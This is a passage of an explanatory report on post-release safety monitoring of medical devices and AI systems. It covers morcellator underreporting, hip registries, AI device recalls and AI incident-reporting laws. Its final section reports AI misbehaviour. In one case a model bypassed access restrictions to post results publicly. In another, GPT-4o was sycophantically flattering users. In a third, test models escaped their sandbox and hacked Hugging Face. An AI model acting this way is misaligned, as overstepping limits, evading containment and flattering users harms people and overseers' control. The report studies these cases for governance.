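Staff at two hospitals and a physician group told GAO that, before November 2014, doctors would probably not have considered the spread of a hidden cancer reportable, because the morcellator had worked as intended. But the reporting rules also cover harm to which a device contributed through its design or labeling, even if nothing broke. The FDA had to clarify in its November 2014 warning that spreading a hidden cancer counted as a reportable serious injury.

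The patient's cancer also seemed to explain what happened to her, since she had it before the operation. To blame the morcellator, a doctor had to ask whether she would have done better if the surgeon had removed the tissue whole. Doctors can't answer that from one patient's history and have to compare groups of women who had different operations.

The study of hysterectomies allows an estimate of how many cases went unreported. It covered about 203,000 operations over nine quarters, at hospitals that treated roughly 15 percent of US inpatients. Scaled up to the whole country, its figures imply about 47,000 hysterectomies a year with a power morcellator before the warnings. At the FDA's estimate of one in 350, about 135 of those women each year had a hidden sarcoma. The number would be about 24 at the lowest of the critics' estimates, and about five at one in 10,000. These numbers assume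 that the hospitals were typical, and the blade may not have spread the cancer in every case. But the FDA had received no reports before late 2013.

By September 2016 the FDA had 285 reports, only five of which concerned operations after the November 2014 warning. The reports covered more than two decades, but at the FDA's estimate of the risk, about two years of use would have produced that many cases. Manufacturers sent over 88 percent of the reports, and patients, families and doctors sent about 10 percent. Hospitals, where the operations took place, sent less than 2 percent, or five reports at most. FDA officials said that publicity and lawsuits can prompt reports of old events, so the surge in reports after 2013 is weak evidence of when the harm occurred.

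Stricter reporting deadlines would not have helped while nobody suspected the morcellator, but they might have helped if a manufacturer already knew of cases. The Cancer Letter reported that Johnson & Johnson officials had known of patients' deaths and injuries years before Reed's case became public.

### A registry that recorded every hip

DePuy, another Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, introduced its ASR resurfacing hip in Australia in 2003. It put a metal cap on the patient's own thighbone. A total hip replacement version followed in 2004. In both, a metal ball moved against a metal cup, and the wear released cobalt and chromium particles that could destroy the surrounding bone and muscle.

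Australia set up a national joint replacement registry in 1999, and it covered the whole country from 2002. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* explains that every hospital that replaces joints sends the registry a record of each operation, and that the registry checks these against health department data to find any that are missing. The records include revisions, in which surgeons replace a failed implant, so the registry can calculate what share of each model has failed. Hospitals record a revision whatever its cause, so the registry counts it even if nobody suspects the implant or files a complaint.

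A hip model counts as an outlier if its revision rate is more than twice that of comparable implants and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) reports the ASR's results from the registry that Graves directed. Within six years, 13.6 percent of the total hips and 11.1 percent of the resurfacing hips had needed revision. After the first 18 months, the total hip was failing at almost five times the rate of the comparison hips.

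The manufacturer's own reports gave a much weaker signal. An early revision is a reportable event in Australia, but Johnson & Johnson had sent the regulator only 69 reports about the ASR before withdrawing it there, according to *High revision rates*, a chapter from an Australian Senate inquiry. Surgeons had implanted 5,577 of the hips in Australia, so those reports alone would have suggested a failure rate of 1.2 percent.

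### Twenty-seven months from signal to withdrawal

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The Australian registry reports a raised revision rate for the resurfacing hip, but it does not yet count as an outlier |
| September 2007 | The registry tells the Australian regulator that the resurfacing hip is an outlier |
| September 2008 | It reports that the total hip is an outlier too |
| December 2009 | The company withdraws both from the Australian market |
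| April 2010 | The registry for England and Wales reports the ASR to the British regulator |
| August 2010 | The company recalls both hips worldwide |

The Australian regulator met the company in September 2007. Its expert advisers thought the resurfacing hip might be failing because it was difficult to implant, and the company agreed to train surgeons. The advisers did not review the registry's 2007 data until May and June 2008. They did not meet again until December 2009, although the warning about the total hip had arrived before then. The Parliament of Australia describes a woman who received a resurfacing hip in November 2008, 14 months after the first outlier report. She became seriously ill, and neither she nor her surgeon connected her symptoms with the implant until she saw a television program about the implant.

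The regulator had some reason for caution. A high revision rate can come from the surgeons' technique or the choice of patients as well as from a bad design. By the time of the inquiry, the registry had flagged 76 devices, and only 15 of them had left the market. But the regulator could have warned patients and surgeons while it investigated. The training requirement may have protected some patients by accident. Many surgeons were reluctant to take the course, and the company reported that sales had dropped sharply.

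Britain acted later, although it also had a registry. In 2009 the registry for England and Wales published a revision rate of 7.5 percent at three years for the resurfacing hip, more than twice the national benchmark. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014), in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, criticize the British regulator for not suspending the ASR then. By the time the company announced the worldwide recall, the regulator had issued only a general alert about metal-on-metal hips and guidance on positioning the ASR. Surgeons had by then implanted the ASR in about 93,000 people around the world.

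DePuy never sold the resurfacing hip in the United States, because the FDA required a clinical trial before release and DePuy withdrew its application in 2009. But the total hip did reach American patients.

### What a registry costs and what it would miss

MAUDE is a form of passive surveillance, in which a regulator waits for reports. A registry is active surveillance because it follows everyone who has the device, including those whose implants work well. It records how many people have each model and for how long, as well as how many implants fail, so it can compare failure rates between models. Suppose ordinary hips need revision at a rate of 1 percent a year and a faulty model at 2 percent. If 1,000 patients have the faulty model for a year, the registry will record about 20 revisions, compared with the 10 expected for ordinary hips. If the model were no worse than ordinary hips, 20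 or more revisions would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

In *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?*, Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) report that Australia's registry cost AU$42 million between 1999 and 2022. They value its benefits at AU$434 million, including AU$280 million from avoided revisions. The government contributes about AU$2.5 million a year, roughly the cost of 48 hip revisions, and has been able to recover this money from the implant industry since 2009.

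The benefits are much less certain than the costs. To estimate the benefits, Okafor and colleagues compared countries with and without a registry to calculate how many revisions Australia would have had without one. They also assumed that the registry was responsible for a fifth of implant recalls. One of the researchers works for the registry. Even so, the registry would save more than it cost unless the benefits were less than about a tenth of their estimate.

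Registries can't detect every harm. The Australian registry counts revisions, so a patient with a painful hip who never has another operation appears as a success. The registry also could not show how often cobalt from the ASR was poisoning patients. In 2011, Graves told the Senate inquiry that medical journals had described only four such patients in the world, and that the true extent of the problem was unknown. The outlier rule compares each resurfacing hip with other resurfacing hips, so it would miss a fault common to all of them.

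The ASR's failures were also easier to catch than rare harms, because about one in eight of the hips failed within six years. If none of the 5,577 Australian patients had suffered some other harm, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one in 1,900. Countries could combine their records to find rarer problems, but *Early Identification of Poorly Performing Implants in Michigan* notes that no global system exists for identifying poorly performing implants. Each registry has to publish its own findings, and a new design may reach some countries years before others.

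A registry of power morcellators would have revealed the danger only if it recorded cancer and survival. A US registry of fibroid treatments that began enrolling patients in 2015 aimed to include about 10,000 women. About 29 of them would have a hidden sarcoma by the FDA's estimate, and only five by the critics' lowest estimate, too few to compare outcomes precisely after different operations.

Registries for every type of device would be expensive. An editorial published with the study by Everhart and colleagues instead favors active surveillance using the data hospitals and doctors already collect during routine care. For morcellators, researchers could have linked records of fibroid surgery to later cancer diagnoses and deaths, if the surgical records showed which tool the surgeon used.

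## AI medical devices and updates approved in advance

Doctors seldom reported harm from power morcellators, partly because the tools had worked as intended. The same problem arises constantly with AI devices, because even a good diagnostic algorithm is wrong about some patients. By December 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,600 devices that use AI (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). About three-quarters of those authorized by August 2024 were for radiology (Hayes, 2025, *Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*). Nearly all came to market the way morcellators did, after their manufacturers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device.

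### Why a wrong answer seldom looks like a malfunction

A manufacturer must report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This rule works for an infusion pump that stops, because a nurse can see that it has stopped. But software designed to find 90 percent of tumors will miss one in ten even when it works as intended. The radiologist who agreed with the software may blame a miss on human error, or on a tumor too faint for anyone to see. Often nobody discovers the miss until the patient develops symptoms months later. By then the patient may be at another hospital, where the staff don't know that software read the first scan.

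Some errors exist only across many patients. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of software that reports an 80 percent chance of a disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. That estimate may still be correct, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong. A doctor reporting on one patient could not know this.

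Software can also become less accurate after release without anyone changing it. In covariate shift, the mix of patient data the software receives changes, for instance when a hospital uses a tool developed on younger men to test older men. In concept drift, the relationship between the data and the true diagnosis changes, so the same test result no longer implies the same risk. A hospital can detect covariate shift by comparing its patients with those in the training data. It needs the true diagnoses to detect concept drift, and these may take months or years to emerge.

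Suppose a hospital's software reads 10,000 scans a year, 100 of which show a cancer, and the share of cancers it finds falls from 90 to 80 percent. It now misses 20 cancers a year instead of 10. If 20 radiologists share the work, each sees one extra miss every two years, too few for anyone to notice. An auditor who traced all 100 cancers would detect the drop, because software that still found 90 percent would miss 20 or more only about one year in 500.

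Requiring a doctor to check every result doesn't solve the problem by itself. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, gave the example of a clinician who glances at an X-ray after software has interpreted it. Unless the hospital audits these checks, it doesn't know how often they catch a serious error, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless. Babic and colleagues point out that these doctors would have little reason to report the tool, so the regulator would never learn that it doesn't work.

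### What MAUDE contains on AI devices

Reports about medical software were rare before the recent growth in AI devices. MAUDE received 5.1 million reports between 2015 and 2019, and 215 of them were filed under product codes for stand-alone medical software, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*.

Babic and colleagues looked for reports on the AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 to 2023. The agency's list had about 950 AI devices at the time, and their final data set covers 823 devices and 943 reports. The FDA received about that many device reports every six hours, on average, between 2019 and 2022.

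Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes has 319, mostly about misidentifications, and DarioHealth's app-based blood glucose monitor has 275, mainly about incorrect readings. In Babic and colleagues' breakdown, the four product types with the most reports account for 82 percent of the total, which doesn't support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent. They put the equivalent share for devices without AI at about 85 percent, so reports on AI devices are heavily concentrated, but may be no more so than reports on other devices.

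The two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Their makers may be unusually conscientious about reporting, and users caused some of the glucose errors, for example by using expired test strips. Users can also check a glucose reading or a microbe's identity with a second test, which may be why these errors came to light. A platform for monitoring heart patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

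The reports are often incomplete or misleading. All 943 lack the event's location, compared with 90 percent for devices in general, and 32 percent lack the date, compared with 22 percent. Location matters for AI devices because their accuracy can vary between groups of patients. Two reports are classified as deaths, though the text of both indicates that the device wasn't involved. One injury report concerns a patient who received a falsely reassuring heart analysis, which the company later blamed on a human analyst.

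The form also has no category for a decline in accuracy, a mismatch between a hospital's patients and the training data, or software that works worse for one ethnic group. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on substantial changes to the training data or the conditions of use. Manufacturers would also assess accuracy for different groups of patients and check that the software gives similar patients similar results. For example, skin-cancer software that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might wrongly flag more harmless moles on pale patients. Comparing patients with similar moles but different skin tones could reveal this fault, which would not be apparent from a report on a single patient.

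They also suggest labels, like those on food, that describe the patients on whom a company trained and tested its software. A hospital could then see whether its own patients were similar. A more questionable proposal is to have independent investigators examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. The reports would be more accurate, but the warning would come later. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that quarterly updates are limited too, because the patient population can change without the manufacturer knowing.

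### Recalls without reports

Most AI devices reach hospitals with little public evidence of their benefits and risks. The FDA had cleared 691 of them by July 2023. Its public summaries describe a safety assessment for 28 percent of these devices and effects on patient outcomes for three. The summaries may omit evidence that companies gave the agency, but a search that also covered a trial registry and the medical literature found only three devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions (Lunde 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

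Because there is so little evidence from before release, the reports made afterwards matter more. By November 2024, MAUDE had 489 reports about 36 of the 691 devices and none about the other 655.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that took the same route to market.

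That comparison may exaggerate how soon AI devices fail, because many were too new to have had a late recall. But the study's survival estimates, which account for this, also show the risk is highest at the start. An estimated 3.4 percent of devices had their first recall within a year of clearance, and another 3.1 percent over the following two years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7). Testing on patients' data before release may catch faults that would otherwise lead to a recall, but tested devices may also differ in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices and had 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch quickly, but these companies' devices may also be more widely used. The study leaves out software updates that companies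 didn't label as recalls, so it would miss one like Tesla's emergency-light update.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found weaker evidence that clinical studies are linked to fewer recalls. Of the 903 devices analyzed, companies had recalled 43. Devices with no information on clinical studies had an estimated 39 percent higher risk of recall, but the uncertainty ranged from a 16 percent lower risk to a risk 3.5 times as high. The clearest difference was that products combining software with hardware had more than four times the recall risk of software alone, which suggests that many recalls have little to do with the algorithm.

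Companies often recall devices that have no report in MAUDE. Ren and colleagues found MAUDE reports for only 14 of the 43 recalled devices. For 22 of them, they found neither a MAUDE report nor a manufacturer's safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. Similarly, companies recalled 40 of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, and researchers found no MAUDE report for 26 of those. Some of these records had to be matched by name, so researchers may have missed some reports. Even so, companies evidently discover many faults in other ways, perhaps through their own testing or customer complaints that didn't qualify as reportable. That is encouraging when a company looks for faults, but the FDA can't count on reports to reveal them when a company doesn't look.

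### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. According to Acclarent, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

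Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation published in February 2026, compared the reports that the FDA received before and after the change:

| | Before AI, about three years | After AI, about four years |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of malfunctions and injuries | 8 | At least 100 |
| People reportedly injured | 1 | At least 10 |
| Number of operations | Not given | Not given |

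Most of the later injuries allegedly happened because the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it.

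Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate. But the public figures don't include the number of operations, so nobody can calculate the rate of reports per operation. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, that rate stayed about the same. The injuries are even harder to interpret because there are so few. If use only tripled and the risk per operation didn't change, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least 10 of the 11 injuries would fall in the later period.

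Publicity may also have led people to report a larger share of harms, as with morcellators, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about the same event. The two strokes aren't independent evidence either, because both lawsuits concern operations by the same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent.

Even a proven rise in the injury rate wouldn't show that the AI was responsible. The AI features Acclarent described concern anatomy and routes, while most of the alleged errors concern the position of instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The fault could be in the new software, the older tracking system, how the two interact, or how surgeons use them. Investigators could narrow this down by comparing complication rates for the old and new versions in similar patients, ideally with the same surgeons, and by examining the system's logs from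 operations that went wrong.

TruDi has unusually many reports for an AI device. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data but declined to explain each case fully, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

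### How a change control plan works

A company that finds a fault in an AI device may need the FDA's permission to correct it. The agency reviews one version of a device and generally requires another application for later changes that could affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorizes together with the device, lets the manufacturer make specified changes without applying again.

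The FDA proposed the idea for AI software in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Under the law, a manufacturer can make a change that is consistent with its plan as long as the device remains safe and effective. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. Its recommendations aren't binding. It describes a plan with three parts:

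| Part | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks |

According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan doesn't allow software to keep learning on its own without restriction, and it doesn't cover new intended uses or unlimited replacement of the model. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

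Fibresolve is one device with an authorized plan. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developers retrained and updated the device under the plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly rules out). The developers kept the patients in the final test separate from those used for training. They also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

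The fixed targets matter because small declines can add up. If each update may be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points without any update failing its test. Fibresolve's targets prevent this for patients as a whole. But the tests for particular groups compare each update with the previous version, so accuracy for a small group could still decline gradually.

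Few AI medical devices have plans for updates approved in advance. Researchers led by Patryk Dabek found such plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. They could not identify why more companies don't use them. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, how the company will test them, the performance they must achieve and how the company will tell users about them, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Dabek's team checked the 43 plans for a list of changes, a testing protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four in 72 percent.

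### What advance approval can and can't do

A change control plan removes one cause of delay, which is waiting for a regulator to review a repair. It also commits the company to a test before anyone knows the result, which makes it harder to relax the standard for an update that performs poorly. NHTSA had no such commitment to check Tesla's update against when it examined the Autopilot recall.

The plan works best for changes that a company can foresee, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. Rare faults that appear after release are often unforeseen, so the plan may not cover the repair. The company would then have to submit a new application when it most needs to act quickly. The FDA could reduce this problem by authorizing some general safety measures in every plan, such as switching off a faulty function or returning to the previous version.

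Tests under a plan are also too small to find rare errors. Among the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, the median study had 300 patients, counting only the summaries that gave a number. By the rule of three, finding no cases of an error in 300 patients rules out only rates above one in 100. An update that introduced an error affecting one patient in 10,000 would have a 97 percent chance of passing such a test without showing the error. Waymo also validated its software before release, yet its August 2025 update introduced the school-bus fault. A hospital network can limit the damage by installing an update at a few sites first, but only if someone there measures accuracy.

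A plan authorizes a company to update its software, but the company still has to find out that the software needs an update. If accuracy declines and nobody traces the missed diagnoses to the software, the company has no reason to retrain the model. Retraining for another reason may also introduce a new fault that users don't notice. Faster updates make surveillance more important because each version, like each Waymo release, produces less evidence before it is replaced.

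### The FDA's attempts to measure performance in use

The FDA has recognized this gap but hasn't yet closed it. In 2025 it issued draft guidance that discusses plans for detecting changes in a device's data after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. That September it asked the public how best to measure how well AI devices perform in real use. Congress has also ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI also covers monitoring (FDA, 2026).

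Meanwhile the agency lost many of its AI experts. In early 2025 about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for assessing imaging software left or lost their jobs, current and former employees told Reuters. Another unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its 30 staff. A spokesperson for the health department said the FDA was still recruiting experts and applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any others.

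In December, ECRI (2026) announced the most practical step so far, a contract to monitor AI devices in hospitals. ECRI will recruit US hospitals until March 2027, analyze 12 months of data and publish the results on interactive dashboards, according to Yesil. It has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. When Schabacker described the project in November, he gave no timetable or contract value.

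Unlike MAUDE, this project could measure both how often hospitals use a device and how often it is wrong. It could detect a loss of accuracy like the one in the example of 100 cancers, if the hospitals trace what happened to their patients. ECRI could also combine data from many hospitals to find errors too rare for one hospital to notice. But the hospitals that take part may already monitor their software more closely than others, so the results could make AI devices look safer than they are elsewhere. Twelve months is also short for some errors. If software misses a slow-growing cancer in the eleventh month, the patient may not receive the correct diagnosis until after data collection ends.

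## Incident reporting for general-purpose AI

A hospital can check diagnostic software against what later happens to the patient. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do thousands of jobs, and for many of those jobs nobody finds out whether the answer did harm. Their developers still rely heavily on finding and fixing problems after release. In this approach, which they call iterative deployment, they release systems in steps and use what they learn from each release to make the next one safer.

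### The case for gradual release

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld a language model called GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. At the time, it expected AI to advance in one sudden leap, which would make experience with weak systems a poor guide to powerful ones. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each similar enough to the last that experience with one reveals the likely faults of the next. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

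OpenAI acknowledges in a document that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it might limit a dangerous future model to trusted users. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, thought the document still favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. His objection is about the burden of proof. A developer can monitor a system in use wherever that burden falls, but one that releases by default will discover more of its faults through harm to users.

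Gradual release can also begin inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When staff began using the model, it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case they told it to post its results only in the company's chat, but it got around restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately.

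OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. NHTSA sought similar evidence when it asked Tesla how the emergency-light update would have changed each crash. A replay is less conclusive for a language model, which may behave differently the second time even if nothing has been fixed.

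### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Waymo's school-bus fault also arose when a change altered the effect of an existing feature.

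OpenAI's automated tests gave good results before the release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check because people often enjoy flattery. Users' approval had helped cause the fault, and it then helped the faulty model pass the trial. The victim of a car crash knows something has gone wrong, but a user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot answer that encouraged a bad decision.

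OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI credits both its monitoring and user feedback, while VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread public reports from users and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's monitoring included users' complaints.

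Waymo finished its repair eight weeks after the first known school-bus event. OpenAI took only about five days from starting the release to finishing the rollback, partly because it controlled the servers the model ran on. The fault was also easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations with a vast number of people.

A fault that harmed only people in crisis would have been much harder to see. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied in April, about 750,000 people a week were having such conversations. Even if all of them had switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, overall approval would have fallen by only 0.15 percentage points.

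OpenAI, which had not announced this update, promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about behavior block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates.

### What the law requires companies to report

The new AI laws would not have required a report on the GPT-4o update unless it had contributed to a death or some other serious harm. They set high thresholds, and most of the reports stay confidential:

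| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authorities | No duty to publish |
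| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, as above | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymized annual summaries |
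| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Reports exempt from public-records law |

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, if someone dies or is hurt as a result. The fourth, which does not require an injury, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

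According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and by certain routes, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer.

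SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and Article 55 has applied to new models since August 2025. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 73 depends. Even when it applies in full, it will cover a general-purpose model only as part of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

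Outsiders can't yet judge how well incident reporting works. California must begin publishing its summaries of reports by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies, but they must first weigh trade secrets and security. In Europe, reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine them.

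Confidentiality is reasonable here because a detailed report of a security failure could help the next attacker. But a summary could still give the number of reports, the type of failure and whether the company had fixed it.

Two public disputes over SB 53 concern how OpenAI released its models, not whether it reported an incident. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Fortune, 2026). In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

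### A breach that nobody had to report to California

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems. The models escaped the isolated environment that OpenAI had meant to confine them to. They took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

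Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had the records that could explain the attack, but didn't connect it to its own test until several days later.

California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. KQED adds that the law excludes safety tests of this kind. However, that exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and covers only tests designed to provoke it. The more important reason the breach wasn't reportable is that nobody died or was injured. Under a similar rule for cars, NHTSA would have learned of at most one of Avride's 16 crashes. New York's shorter deadline probably wouldn't have helped, because the state's law uses California's definition.

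OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An earlier bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits of leading companies' safety practices, Mission Local reported, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Auditors could look for incidents that a company had missed or chosen not to report, much as hospital inspectors found harms missing from MAUDE.

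A lower threshold would bring in more reports, which staff would have to read. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). But a handful of developers would send far fewer reports than the thousands of device manufacturers that report to the FDA. Requiring developers to report every unauthorized break-in by a model, whether or not anyone was hurt, would be a manageable start. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, since SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy.

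### What public incident databases can show

Because so few official records are public, researchers rely on databases compiled from news stories. One of the largest is the AI Incident Database, which counts near misses as incidents and held 962 incidents in March 2025. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all of them and the 4,743 news reports behind them.

The database's founders took aviation as their model, but aviation has investigators who can examine the wreckage and question the crew. News stories seldom contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. Since 2023 the editors have also recorded public responses from the companies or people responsible, but have found them for only 5.8 percent of new incidents. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is more useful for studying how society reacts to harms. For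 example, incidents involving large technology companies often drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the strongest demands for new laws.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analyzed 480 incidents and found that companies' internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5 percent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The 5 percent figure understates how well companies monitor, because faults they find and fix quietly seldom become news.

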